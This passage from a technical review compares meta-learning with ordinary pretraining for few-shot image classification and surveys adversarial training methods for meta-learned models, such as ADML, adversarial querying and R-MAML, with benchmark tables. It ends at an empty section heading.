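Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, reran the comparison with the same backbones, optimiser and data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) for every method. Their baseline was linear probing, in which they pretrained a backbone on the base classes and then trained a new head for 100 iterations. The meta-learning methods were first-order MAML and three metric learners (ProtoNet, MatchingNet and RelationNet), which classify a query image by comparing its features with those of the support images.

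With a four-layer network, augmentation alone raised the baseline's accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 36.35% to 42.11% with one example per class and from 54.50% to 62.53% with five. MAML scored 46.47% and 62.71% in the same experiments, so it led by 4.36 percentage points with one example per class but only 0.18 with five. A variant of the baseline beat MAML in both settings, reaching 48.24% and 66.43%. Its head scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the class's weights, which encourages images of one class to have similar features.

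These figures also help to explain why Raghu and colleagues got only 54.4% on 5-shot tasks with ordinary classification training, against 61.5% with MAML. They classified by comparing features, without fitting a head. With a nearest-neighbour rule, Chen and colleagues got a similar 56.68% from ordinary pretrained features, but a linear head raised this to 62.53%. Most of the 5-shot gap therefore seems to come from how the two studies used the features rather than from the features themselves.

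Larger networks changed the ranking of the methods further. The table shows 5-way 5-shot accuracy for four of the methods. CUB is a dataset of 200 bird species. In the last column, the networks trained on mini-ImageNet and then classified CUB birds.

| Method | mini-ImageNet, four layers | mini-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | CUB, ResNet-18 | mini-ImageNet to CUB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, linear head | 62.53% | 74.27% | 82.85% | 65.57% |
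| Pretraining, cosine head | 66.43% | 75.68% | 83.58% | 62.04% |
| ProtoNet | 64.24% | 73.68% | 86.64% | 62.02% |
| First-order MAML | 62.71% | 65.72% | 83.47% | 51.34% |

On mini-ImageNet, the larger network raised accuracy by almost 12 points for linear probing but only 3 for MAML. The ResNets were deeper, but they also received images of 224 × 224 pixels instead of 84 × 84.

The last column is the closest to the station's situation. *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019) reports that only 3 of the 64 usual training classes in mini-ImageNet are birds, and none of the three is in CUB. Linear probing beat every meta-learning method in that column, and it beat MAML by 14 points. Chen and colleagues argue that meta-learning methods train only on tasks from one dataset and so never learn to adapt to a different kind of image.

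That 14-point gap reflects the amount of training as well as the starting weights. MAML took only a few steps on the support set, while the new head in linear probing trained for 100 iterations. When Chen and colleagues let MAML take 100 steps, its accuracy rose significantly, especially on the CUB birds. Extra training did not help every method, though. Replacing ProtoNet's class averages with a trained head could lower its accuracy when the test classes resembled the training classes.

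Pretraining also processed more images before adaptation than meta-learning did. It ran for 400 passes over the base classes of mini-ImageNet, or about 15.4 million images counting repeats, while the 40,000 training tasks for 5-shot meta-learning contained about 4.2 million. More meta-training might not have helped, though, because the best validation scores with the four-layer network came after 24,600 to 37,100 tasks, before training ended.

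Meta-learning kept a clear lead in two settings. When both training and test classes were CUB birds, with one example per class and a ResNet-18, MatchingNet scored 73.49% and ProtoNet 72.99%, against 65.51% for linear probing. In the other setting, four-layer networks trained on Omniglot's handwritten characters classified digits and English letters from another dataset, EMNIST. With one example per class, the four meta-learning methods scored 70% to 76% and the two baselines about 64%. With five, all six methods scored between 86% and 89%. Chen and colleagues attribute the baselines' lower scores with one example to overfitting, as the baselines had no augmentation in this experiment. So a change of dataset does not always favour ordinary pretraining.

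### Fine-tuning with unlabelled images

Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, made the case for ordinary pretraining with a larger network and a different way of adapting it. They also began with standard classification on the base classes. For a new task, they added a head whose weights for each class were the normalised average of the network's outputs on that class's support images, much like ProtoNet's prototypes. They then trained all the weights, backbone included, for 25 epochs to minimise

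(1/N_S) Σ −log p(y | x) + (1/N_Q) Σ H(p(· | x)).

The first sum is the usual cross-entropy loss over the N_S labelled support images. The second runs over the N_Q query images and needs no labels. H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low when the network strongly favours one class, so this term encourages confident predictions on the query images. Using the query images in this way makes the method transductive. The station could use it with all the photographs it has yet to sort, and it works even with a single query image.

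This method outperformed the best published few-shot methods on mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS and two other benchmarks, using the same settings on all four. Tuning the settings for each dataset and number of examples would have added 1 to 2 points. But the comparison did not match backbones. Dhillon and colleagues used a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network far larger than the four-layer networks in the original MAML and ProtoNet results. They criticise earlier papers for comparing methods that use different architectures, and say they do not regard their baseline as the right solution to few-shot learning.

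They also criticise how researchers report accuracy. A confidence interval around the average shrinks as the number of test tasks grows, even if accuracy varies greatly from task to task. Chen and colleagues, for instance, gave a margin of ±0.70 points for linear probing on CUB birds, averaged over 600 tasks. This implies a standard deviation between tasks of 0.70 × √600 / 1.96, or about 9 points. Scoring each task on only 80 query images would by itself produce a standard deviation of roughly 5 points. The station has only one task, so its result could easily differ from the published average by more than the best methods differ from one another.

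In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) returned to linear probing, using a backbone trained on all the base classes together. This outperformed the best few-shot methods of the time. Self-distillation, in which a new copy of the network learns to reproduce the first one's predictions, improved accuracy further. They conclude that good features can matter more than a sophisticated meta-learning algorithm. Raghu and colleagues' experiments with frozen MAML backbones are consistent with this, since MAML gained little from changing its features for each task.

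### Comparisons across many datasets

Mini-ImageNet has few classes and only one kind of image. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021) combined two much broader collections, Meta-Dataset and VTAB. Meta-Dataset comes from meta-learning research and contains few-shot tasks from many image datasets. VTAB comes from transfer-learning research and includes ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and "structured" tasks such as counting objects.

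Big Transfer (BiT), which combines large-scale ordinary pretraining with fine-tuning, was the strongest method on average. It beat the competing approaches on Meta-Dataset even when trained only on ImageNet. Meta-learning methods trained on Meta-Dataset did poorly on VTAB. Scaling up did not help BiT on the Meta-Dataset tasks that differed most from its training data.

*Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) lists the accuracies from this comparison and adds a newer method, Simple CNAPs with LITE. ProtoMAML is a version of MAML whose head starts from ProtoNet's class averages, and MD-Transfer is an earlier method based on ordinary pretraining.

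| Method | Training before adaptation | Backbone | Meta-Dataset | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | Ordinary | ResNet-18 | 71.5% | 64.3% |
| MD-Transfer | Ordinary | ResNet-18 | 63.4% | 55.6% |
| ProtoMAML | Meta-learning | ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| ProtoNet | Meta-learning | ResNet-18 | 60.3% | 40.2% |
| CTX | Meta-learning | ResNet-34 | 71.6% | 50.5% |
| Simple CNAPs with LITE | Meta-learning | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9% | 51.4% |

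The first four rows share a backbone. On Meta-Dataset, BiT scored 7 points higher than ProtoMAML and 8 points higher than MD-Transfer, the other method with ordinary pretraining. The details of pretraining and fine-tuning therefore mattered at least as much there as the choice between ordinary pretraining and meta-learning. The result is clearer on VTAB, where both ordinary methods beat all four meta-learning methods. The gap is widest on the structured tasks, where BiT scored 53.0% and ProtoMAML 31.5%.

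Simple CNAPs with LITE, using a different backbone, overtook BiT on Meta-Dataset. It improved mainly by training on larger images. The same method and backbone scored 73.9% with larger images and 68.4% at 84 pixels. Meta-learning has to process a whole support set at once, so memory often restricts it to small images, which may explain some of its deficit in earlier comparisons.

### Measuring task diversity

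Another possible reason for the conflicting results is that the tasks in the usual benchmarks are too similar. If one set of features suits every task, a method that learns how to adapt has little advantage over one that only learns good features.

*Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) compares pretraining with MAML using a measure of this, the diversity coefficient. The coefficient first turns each task into a list of numbers. A fixed, already trained network processes the task's images, and for each weight the method computes the Fisher information, which is large when a small change to that weight would change the predictions a lot. Two tasks that depend on the same weights produce similar lists. The diversity coefficient of a benchmark is the average cosine distance between the lists F₁ and F₂ of two randomly chosen tasks:

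diversity = E[ 1 − F₁ · F₂ / (‖F₁‖ ‖F₂‖) ].

It is close to 0 if all the tasks rely on the same weights in the same proportions, and higher if they rely on different ones.

According to *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025), the comparison showed that a pretrained model can outperform MAML in certain circumstances, which is narrower than claiming that pretraining is better in general. The 2025 paper extends the comparison in computer vision and argues that MAML makes better use of diverse data than pretraining. Both papers mostly concern MAML, so their results may not apply to ProtoNet and other metric learners. The coefficient also depends on the network that computes it. It measures how much the training tasks differ from one another, but the station needs to know how much they differ from its own task.

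### Pretraining within and outside the target domain

Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, studied that second kind of difference. In-domain pretraining is their term for the usual benchmark practice of pretraining on other classes of the same dataset. A real user with five photographs per class may have no large labelled collection of similar images, so Galan-Cuenca and colleagues compared in-domain pretraining with pretraining on a different dataset and with no pretraining.

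The study used eight datasets. Five contain written or musical symbols, one contains medical images, and the other two are mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS. It tested ProtoNet, MatchingNet and RelationNet on 5-way and 20-way tasks with 1, 5 or 10 examples per class. All images were 40 × 40 pixels, and each result covers five runs with 4,000 test tasks each. All pretraining used few-shot tasks, so the study compares sources of data for metric learners. It did not test MAML or compare meta-learning with ordinary pretraining.

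In-domain pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points over training from scratch on the support set, compared with 23.75 points for supervised pretraining on a different domain. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call the 9.66-point difference the optimistic bias of the standard benchmarks. It is an estimate of how much accuracy a user would lose, on average, by having to pretrain on another kind of image.

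This average combines very different results. In-domain pretraining gained about 37 to 46 points on the symbol datasets, but only 13.43 on CIFAR-FS and 9.97 on mini-ImageNet. The bias was also much smaller on these two, at 2.98 and 2.02 points. One likely reason is that both contain everyday photographs and each could serve as a source for the other. A station that photographs birds in daylight can probably find suitable pretraining images easily, but one with thermal cameras might face a gap closer to those on the symbol datasets.

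Accuracy depended heavily on the source dataset. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot, pretraining on Omniglot's own training classes gave 61.7%, while pretraining on each of the seven other datasets gave between 45.5% and 72.6%, so the best outside source beat in-domain pretraining. Across all 20-way tasks, outside pretraining gained only 10 points on average, and it lowered accuracy on mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS.

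Further training on the support set recovered part of the lost accuracy. After outside pretraining it added 7.69 points on average, rising from 3.80 with one example per class to 9.12 with five and 10.15 with ten. After in-domain pretraining it added 1.37 points on average, and with one example per class it slightly reduced accuracy. Adding these average gains to the earlier averages cuts the gap between the two kinds of pretraining from 9.66 points to about 3.3. This is a rough estimate, because the study also reports a lower average for outside pretraining followed by further training, which would leave a gap of nearly 7 points.

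Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also asked whether the outside images need labels. Their better method without labels treats every image as its own class. To build a 5-way 5-shot training task, the algorithm picks five images and makes five altered copies of each by cropping, rotating, blurring or recolouring it. The copies form the support set and the originals form the query set. The network learns which changes to ignore without needing labels for what the images show.

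With adaptation on the support set, this method gained 27.71 points over no pretraining, nearly the same as the 27.97 points from pretraining with labels. Neither figure is comparable with the 23.75 points above, which exclude adaptation. Without adaptation, the gains were 19.78 and 20.35 points respectively. The 20.35 and the 23.75 both describe labelled outside pretraining without adaptation, so the study must have averaged them differently. A second method, which grouped the images into clusters and treated each cluster as a class, gained less, 24.98 points with adaptation.

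Since labels mattered less than the choice of source, the researchers also looked for ways to choose a source in advance. Using a score that combines many measures of similarity between datasets typically gave accuracy within 1.37 points of the best available source. They chose this score because it correlated with gains they had already measured, so it may do worse on new domains. Simply choosing a source of the same general kind as the target, such as natural images for natural images, came within 2.41 points.

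The size of these gains depends on how well the models were trained, and they may have been undertrained. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, in-domain pretraining reached an average accuracy of 62.3%. Chen and colleagues got 97% to 98% from the same three types of model on tasks of that size, after training on up to 60,000 tasks instead of 4,000. Their image sizes and training classes also differed, but the accuracy gap is large enough that the 9.66 points should not be treated as a fixed property of few-shot benchmarks.

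### Model size and the amount of data

Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, varied network size and the amount of data together, which the image studies had mostly not done. Their models classified five-second recordings of ground motion as containing an earthquake signal or only noise. They built 243 tasks by adding simulated signals to real noise, with different types of earthquake and underground structure in each task. The test tasks were separate and differed from the training tasks, and a further 35 tasks used real earthquakes.

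The study compared Reptile and first-order MAML against ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning, and against training a separate model from scratch on each test task. Where possible, all methods used the same network, optimiser, batch size and stopping rule. The networks came in four sizes, and even the largest was small by current standards.

Meta-learning adapted faster and overfitted less when the network was small or data were scarce. With more data and larger networks, fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model did about as well. On the real earthquakes, the meta-learned models matched or beat the pretrained ones in almost every setting. Myren and colleagues compared the best accuracy each model reached during fine-tuning, but a user with few labels could not identify when a model had reached its best. Because the accuracy of the ordinary pretrained models sometimes peaked and then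 fell, the comparison probably overstates how well they would do in practice.

On the real earthquakes, meta-learning and pretraining beat training from scratch on the test task when the training tasks were small and each new task had at least five labelled examples per class. When the training tasks were large, both did worse than training from scratch. Myren and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of data becomes so specialised that it needs more examples to learn something very different. On the simulated test tasks, which were closer to the training data, meta-learning and pretraining usually remained better.

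They also tested whether diverse training tasks help. One version of meta-training drew tasks evenly from different groups instead of drawing each task with equal probability. This lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks and raised it on the real earthquakes. In both cases, the method that drew more tasks similar to the test tasks had higher accuracy. A high diversity coefficient may therefore help mainly by making it more likely that some training tasks resemble the new one.

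### A theory of how more training data helps

Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, prove that more data before adaptation reduces the number of examples needed afterwards in one kind of meta-learning, an effect that none of the above explains. Their method looks for features on which a simple head is enough, because a simple head needs fewer examples.

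Let J be the complexity of the head, for example its number of non-zero weights, and n the number of examples for the new task. The error of the trained model is at most proportional to

A(J) + J · ln(n) / n.

A(J) is the error that remains even with the best head of that complexity, and it falls as J grows. The second term comes from having to estimate the head from limited data, and it rises with J. Suppose that A(J) falls in proportion to J^(−2α), where a larger α means better features. The best compromise between the two terms then gives an error proportional to

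(n / ln n)^(−β), with β = 2α / (2α + 1).

Improving the features from α = ½ to α = 1 raises β from ½ to ⅔. If the constants stay the same, this reduces the error by a factor of about 1.7 with 100 examples and 2.3 with 1,000.

During meta-training, the algorithm estimates for each training domain how complex a head it needs. It takes the smallest complexity beyond which a more complex head changes the predictions by no more than the expected noise. It then chooses the features for which the most demanding domain needs the simplest head. With more data the estimates become more accurate, and the error on a new task is at most proportional to

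(n / ln n)^(−β* + O(1 / (ln m)^γ)).

Here β* is the best possible exponent for all the domains together, m is the number of training examples per domain, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. As m grows, the exponent approaches its ideal value and the error falls faster with each new example. The improvement may be very slow, because even with γ = 1, halving this part of the bound requires doubling ln m, for example by going from 1,000 examples per domain to a million.

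The theorem covers regression, not classification, and requires the number of domains to grow with m. It also assumes that the set of possible features has properties that nobody has yet shown for any concrete set. Fukuchi and colleagues added a penalty on model complexity to MAML, first-order MAML, ProtoNet and R2-D2, trained the models on mini-ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The penalty reduced the error for a given number of examples. The experiments did not compare these models with ordinary pretraining, which also tends to improve with more data, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either starting point.

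### Conditions that favoured each starting point

Meta-learned weights have done best with small networks, one example per class and test tasks that resemble the training tasks. MAML's early lead on mini-ImageNet and its success on small seismic models both fit this pattern. ProtoNet and MatchingNet kept their lead on CUB with a larger network, but they could train on 100 other bird species. If the station had a similar collection, ProtoNet would be a sensible choice.

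Without one, ordinary pretraining is the safer starting point. Its advantage has been clearest with larger backbones, at least five examples per class, and test images unlike those in the meta-learning benchmark. It also works better when the number of classes changes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18 on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, all the meta-learning methods had been trained on 5-way tasks. On 20-way tests, pretraining with a cosine head scored 50.85% and ProtoNet 44.96%. They could not run MAML on these tests because its head has a fixed number of outputs. But pretraining with an ordinary linear head scored only 42.03%, so its advantage over ProtoNet depended on the head.

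Training from scratch has given higher clean accuracy only where the new task was very different and had plenty of its own data. With 25 photographs, the station does not have enough data.

The two kinds of training can also be combined. Zeng (2025), in *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination*, first pretrained a ResNet-12 on all the base classes of mini-ImageNet and then trained it on 20,000 few-shot tasks. The resulting model reached 66.92% on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 82.47% on 5-shot, compared with published results of 62.64% and 78.63% for MetaOptNet. Pretraining does not account for all of the gain, because the two methods differ in more than their starting weights.

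## Training a shared initialisation to resist attack

High clean accuracy gives a meta-learned initialisation no protection against attack. Using 20-step PGD at 8/255, Goldblum and colleagues reduced three ordinarily trained methods, ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet, to 0.00% accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet. All three also scored zero on CIFAR-FS and with one example per class. A classifier that gave the same answer for every photograph would score 20% on a 5-way task even under attack, because no perturbation could change its answer. Robust accuracy on such tasks therefore means little unless it exceeds 20%.

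MetaOptNet's score of zero is the most surprising, because its head separates classes by a wide margin. But that margin is in feature space, and a small change in the pixels can move the features a long way unless the backbone has learned to prevent it.

The simplest remedy is to leave meta-training unchanged and use robust fine-tuning on the support set, so the field station would train on perturbed copies of its 25 photographs. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with an ordinary MAML initialisation and 7-step PGD. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.25% to 32.45%. Adaptation lasted only ten gradient steps, probably too few to make a fragile backbone robust. The results looked better on Omniglot, where robust accuracy rose from 82.28% to 87.94%, but the model already resisted most attacks there without robust fine-tuning.

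They also tried using DefenseGAN to clean up test images before classifying them. It replaces each image with the most similar one a generative network can produce. With R2-D2 on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, it reached 28.05% robust accuracy but cut clean accuracy from 82.81% to 35.15%, even though the generator had trained on all the CIFAR-100 classes, including those in the test tasks. The alternative is to meta-train on perturbed images, in the inner loop, the outer loop or both.

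### Attacks in both loops

Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, used them in both. Their method, ADML, makes a perturbed copy of every support and query image. For each task it then adapts the starting weights θ twice, once on the clean support images and once on the perturbed ones:

θ_clean = θ − α∇L(θ; clean support), and θ_adv = θ − α∇L(θ; perturbed support).

The outer loop tests each adapted network on the opposite kind of image, updating θ to lower the loss of θ_adv on clean query images and of θ_clean on perturbed ones. The starting weights therefore have to work for both kinds of image, whichever kind the network adapts to. As a simpler baseline, Yin and colleagues mixed clean and perturbed images in both loops of MAML.

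They measured robustness with FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, at a perturbation size of 2, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet with clean support images, ADML scored 59.38% on clean queries and 57.03% on attacked ones. The mixed baseline scored 57.13% and 41.65% respectively, and ordinary MAML scored 61.45% and 36.65%.

Other results in the same paper show that this attack was too weak. On 5-shot CIFAR-100 tasks, ADML scored 65.68% under attack at size 2 but 59.15% at size 0.2. True robust accuracy cannot rise with perturbation size, so it is at most about 59% at size 2. Yin and colleagues took their results as evidence that ADML stays stable as perturbations grow, but the network more likely learned to handle the particular perturbations that FGSM produces at size 2, the only size they used in training.

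Goldblum and colleagues reimplemented ADML and tested it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, it reached 47.75% clean accuracy and 18.49% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is lower than a model would get by always giving the same answer. The perturbations were both larger and better chosen than those in the ADML paper, so comparing the two papers does not show how much of the drop in robust accuracy came from their size and how much from the stronger attack method.

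ADML is also meant to handle perturbed support images after deployment. This threat differs from perturbed test images because someone would have to tamper with the station's labelled photographs before it trained on them. *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (2020) studies such attacks, which try to make the meta-learner produce a harmful classifier. The robust accuracies below are all for clean support sets.

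### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues' own method, adversarial querying, perturbs only the query images. Let A(θ, S) be the weights that result from adapting θ to the support set S by any procedure, such as MAML's gradient steps or R2-D2's ridge regression. The objective is

minimise over θ: E[ max L(A(θ, S), x + δ, y) ], the maximum running over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is a query image with label y, and E is the average over tasks and their query images. This is the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues with the adapted weights in place of θ. Each round of training has four steps:

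1. Sample tasks, each with a support set and a query set.
2. Adapt the starting weights to the clean support images.
3. Use PGD to perturb the query images so that they raise the loss of the adapted network.
4. Update the starting weights to lower that loss, differentiating through the adaptation in step 2.

The attack should target the query loss because the query images stand in for the photographs that the station will classify later. If the adapted network has a low loss on perturbed query images, it should also resist attacks on new photographs. Attacking only the support images would instead prepare the weights for a station that trains on perturbed photographs and then classifies clean ones.

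Keeping the support set clean also helps the user. The station can adapt the network in the ordinary way, without generating attacks, and heads such as MetaOptNet's can keep their fast solvers. The extra time is spent in meta-training, where time per epoch rose by a factor of 1.4 for ProtoNet, 2.7 for R2-D2 and 4.7 for MetaOptNet. For R2-D2, the full 60 epochs would take about 11 hours instead of 4 hours on four graphics cards.

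The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracies after adversarial querying, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Goldblum and colleagues did not report results for MAML on CIFAR-FS.

| Method | mini-ImageNet, clean | mini-ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-FS, clean | CIFAR-FS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 33.45% | 23.07% | – | – |
| ProtoNet | 52.04% | 27.99% | 63.53% | 40.11% |
| R2-D2 | 57.87% | 31.52% | 69.25% | 44.80% |
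| MetaOptNet | 60.71% | 28.08% | 71.07% | 43.79% |

These are large improvements on zero, but clean accuracy fell substantially. On mini-ImageNet, R2-D2 lost 15 points and MAML lost 27. With one example per class, the four methods had robust accuracies between 17.69% and 20.59% on mini-ImageNet, so the training gave no useful robustness there. On CIFAR-FS, also with one example per class, the three methods tested had robust accuracies of 26% to 32%.

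A stronger attack made little difference to the best mini-ImageNet result. With 20 random restarts, PGD lowered R2-D2's robust accuracy from 31.52% to 30.31%. Goldblum and colleagues also tried PGD with momentum, under which robust accuracy was 31.87%. They did not use AutoAttack, which might have lowered the figures further.

### Effects of attacking the support set

To find out whether support attacks add anything, Goldblum and colleagues compared MAML initialisations that differed in which images the attacker could perturb during meta-training. They then adapted each initialisation to the test tasks in two ways, with ordinary fine-tuning and with robust fine-tuning. These are the results on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, again at 8/255:

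| Meta-training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after robust fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 60.25% | 0.03% | 1.55% |
| Query attacks | 33.45% | 23.07% | 23.29% |
| Support and query attacks | 29.98% | 22.55% | 23.03% |
| ADML | 47.75% | 18.49% | 20.23% |

Adding support attacks lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and robust accuracy by half a point. The difference in robustness is weak evidence by itself, since both initialisations scored barely above the 20% that a constant answer would get. On 1-shot mini-ImageNet the order reversed, with 19.07% for attacks on both sets and 17.90% for query attacks alone, both below 20%.

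The Omniglot results are more informative because the accuracies are high enough to compare. On 5-shot tasks with ordinary fine-tuning, training with query attacks alone gave 95.85% robust accuracy, and training with attacks on both the support and query sets gave 77.73%. Robust fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the initialisation trained on both attacks to 95.65%. An initialisation trained with support attacks therefore seems to need perturbed support images after deployment too, and even then it was no better than one trained with query attacks alone.

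*A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) reports a similar result without meta-learning. Perturbing the few labelled examples while fitting a linear head took more computation and lowered accuracy.

Adversarial querying beats ADML on both clean and robust accuracy when it is used with R2-D2, but not when it is used with MAML. When both methods use MAML, ADML has 14 points more clean accuracy and about 5 points less robust accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues say that adversarial querying is better on both measures, but part of the advantage they report comes from R2-D2.

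### Choice of head and loss

A network's robustness depends partly on which layers it adapts. When MAML with adversarial querying adapted only the head, rather than all layers, in both training and testing, its clean accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet rose from 33.45% to 40.06% and its robust accuracy from 23.07% to 25.15%.

Among methods that adapt only the head, robustness also depends on the type of head. Goldblum and colleagues meta-trained R2-D2's backbone with each of three heads, using adversarial querying. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, R2-D2's ridge regression head reached 31.52% robust accuracy, ProtoNet's class averages 28.39% and MetaOptNet's support vector machine 24.68%. After ordinary meta-training on the same backbone, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet had nearly the same clean accuracy (73.02% and 73.15%), so clean accuracy is a poor guide to which head will be more robust.

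They also replaced the query loss with the TRADES loss of Zhang and colleagues, in which the weight β sets the emphasis on robustness. With R2-D2 and β = 3, robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet rose from 31.52% to 32.30%, but clean accuracy fell from 57.87% to 51.51%. On CIFAR-FS, robust accuracy rose by 1.7 points and clean accuracy fell by 7.8. At β = 6, the reported mini-ImageNet figures drop to 34.29% clean and 22.04% robust accuracy. This may be a copying error, since they almost match the paper's 1-shot figures of 34.27% and 22.00%.

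### Weighting robustness against clean accuracy

Adversarial querying ignores the loss on clean query images, which helps to explain why clean accuracy falls so far. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, kept both losses. Their method, R-MAML, adapts to clean support images and then minimises

L_Q(θ′) + γ · R_Q(θ′),

averaged over tasks. L_Q is the adapted network's loss on clean query images, R_Q is its loss on perturbed ones, and γ sets the weight of the robust term. With γ = 0 this is ordinary MAML. As γ grows without limit, the clean term stops mattering and the method becomes adversarial querying. A search over several values led Wang and colleagues to γ = 0.2, which gives the clean loss five times the weight of the robust loss.

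They trained a four-layer network on 5-way 1-shot mini-ImageNet and tested it on 2,400 tasks under 10-step PGD attacks. The perturbation size was 2/255, compared with 8/255 in the work of Goldblum and colleagues, so the robust accuracies are not directly comparable.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6% | 3.17% | 42 |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% | 52 |
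| R-MAML | 40.9% | 22.9% | 54 |
| R-MAML, one-step attack | 40.82% | 23.04% | 44 |
| R-MAML, adapting only the head | 37.46% | 22.7% | 36 |
| R-MAML with contrastive learning | 38.60% | 26.81% | not reported |

R-MAML's clean accuracy is 11 points higher than that of adversarial querying, and its robust accuracy is 2 points lower. Wang and colleagues call this a much better trade-off. It looks less one-sided when robust accuracy is compared with the 20% that a model would score by always giving the same answer. Adversarial querying exceeds that baseline by 4.9 points and R-MAML by only 2.9.

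The first row also shows how much a one-step attack can overstate robustness. Yin and colleagues had measured 28.63% accuracy for ordinary MAML on 1-shot mini-ImageNet under FGSM at size 2. If their scale ran from 0 to 255, the perturbation limit was the same as here, where accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 3.17%.

Wang and colleagues also tested R-MAML with robust losses in both loops. At perturbation sizes up to 10/255, its robust accuracy was nearly the same as with a robust loss in the outer loop only. Robust fine-tuning on the test tasks also helped little, raising robust accuracy from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowering clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%. Both results support Goldblum and colleagues' decision to leave the support set clean.

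To explain their results, Wang and colleagues examined what the features respond to by changing an input image to increase a single feature as much as possible. In both versions of R-MAML, the change traced the outlines of the object in the image, but in ordinary MAML it did not. Ordinary fine-tuning left these patterns almost unchanged. This fits the idea that the outer loop builds robust features and that a short adaptation barely changes them, although pictures of a few features are not a strong test of it.

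### Contrastive learning

The best robust accuracy in the table came from adding a contrastive loss, which needs no labels. The algorithm makes altered copies of each query image by cropping or rotating it, for example, and also treats the adversarially perturbed image as a copy. For a pair of copies of the same image, the loss is

−log[ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the inner product of the two copies' features, each s⁻ is the inner product with the features of a different image, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when copies of one image have similar features and different images do not. Because the perturbed image counts as a copy, the network also learns to give it nearly the same features as the original.

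This version scored 9 points higher than adversarial querying on clean accuracy and 1.9 points higher on robust accuracy. It also used the TRADES loss for its robust term. R-MAML with TRADES but no contrastive loss scored 39.06% on clean accuracy and 23.56% on robust accuracy, so the contrastive loss seems to account for most of the gain in robustness.

A larger network did not make the 1-shot models more robust. With a ResNet-18, the contrastive version scored 43.98% on clean images, slightly above ordinary MAML's 43.1%. Its robust accuracy at 2/255 was 21.47%, compared with 20.05% for adversarial querying and 19.94% for plain R-MAML.

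On CIFAR-FS, Wang and colleagues used perturbations of 8/255, so their results can be roughly compared with those of Goldblum and colleagues. The contrastive version reached 57.95% clean and 35.30% robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks, while MAML with adversarial querying reached 52.32% and 33.96%. Goldblum and colleagues had reported 69.25% and 44.80% for R2-D2 with adversarial querying, under 20 steps of PGD instead of 10. The backbones and training settings differed, but the gap suggests that replacing MAML's inner loop with a better head can help more than refining the loss.

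### Cheaper training

R-MAML normally runs several PGD steps to perturb each batch of query images. The faster version in the table starts from a random point within the perturbation limit and takes a single gradient step. This cut the time per epoch from 54 minutes to 44, close to ordinary MAML's 42, with almost no change in accuracy. The resulting network withstood 10-step PGD as well as one trained with the multi-step version. A one-step attack can therefore be good enough for training, although it is a poor test of robustness.

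Adapting only the head saved more time, bringing robust training down to 36 minutes per epoch, less than ordinary MAML took with all its layers adapting. It also lowered R-MAML's clean accuracy by 3.4 points and its robust accuracy by 0.2 points, whereas Goldblum and colleagues had found that adapting only the head improved both. Their tasks had five examples per class and larger perturbations, and their loss had no clean term. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

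Another method, LCAT, changes how often the algorithm generates attacks. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *MAD* that it achieves similar results to adversarial querying with half the adversarial training time.

### Recent few-shot defences

Newer work on robust few-shot classification has moved away from MAML. In *ANROT-HELANet*, Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025) compare classes by a statistical distance between feature distributions and report resilience to perturbations as large as 0.30. That is nearly ten times 8/255 and would let an attacker change every pixel by almost a third of its full range. A claim like this needs testing with AutoAttack or an attack tailored to the model.

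*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) starts from a pretrained vision-language model, which links images with text, and trains only prompts, small sets of vectors that steer the model. Averaged over 11 datasets, the method's overall score under adversarial few-shot testing rose from 19.96% with one example per class to 24.78% with four and 30.11% with sixteen. The method scored higher than the others compared at each number of examples.

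### Attack types as tasks

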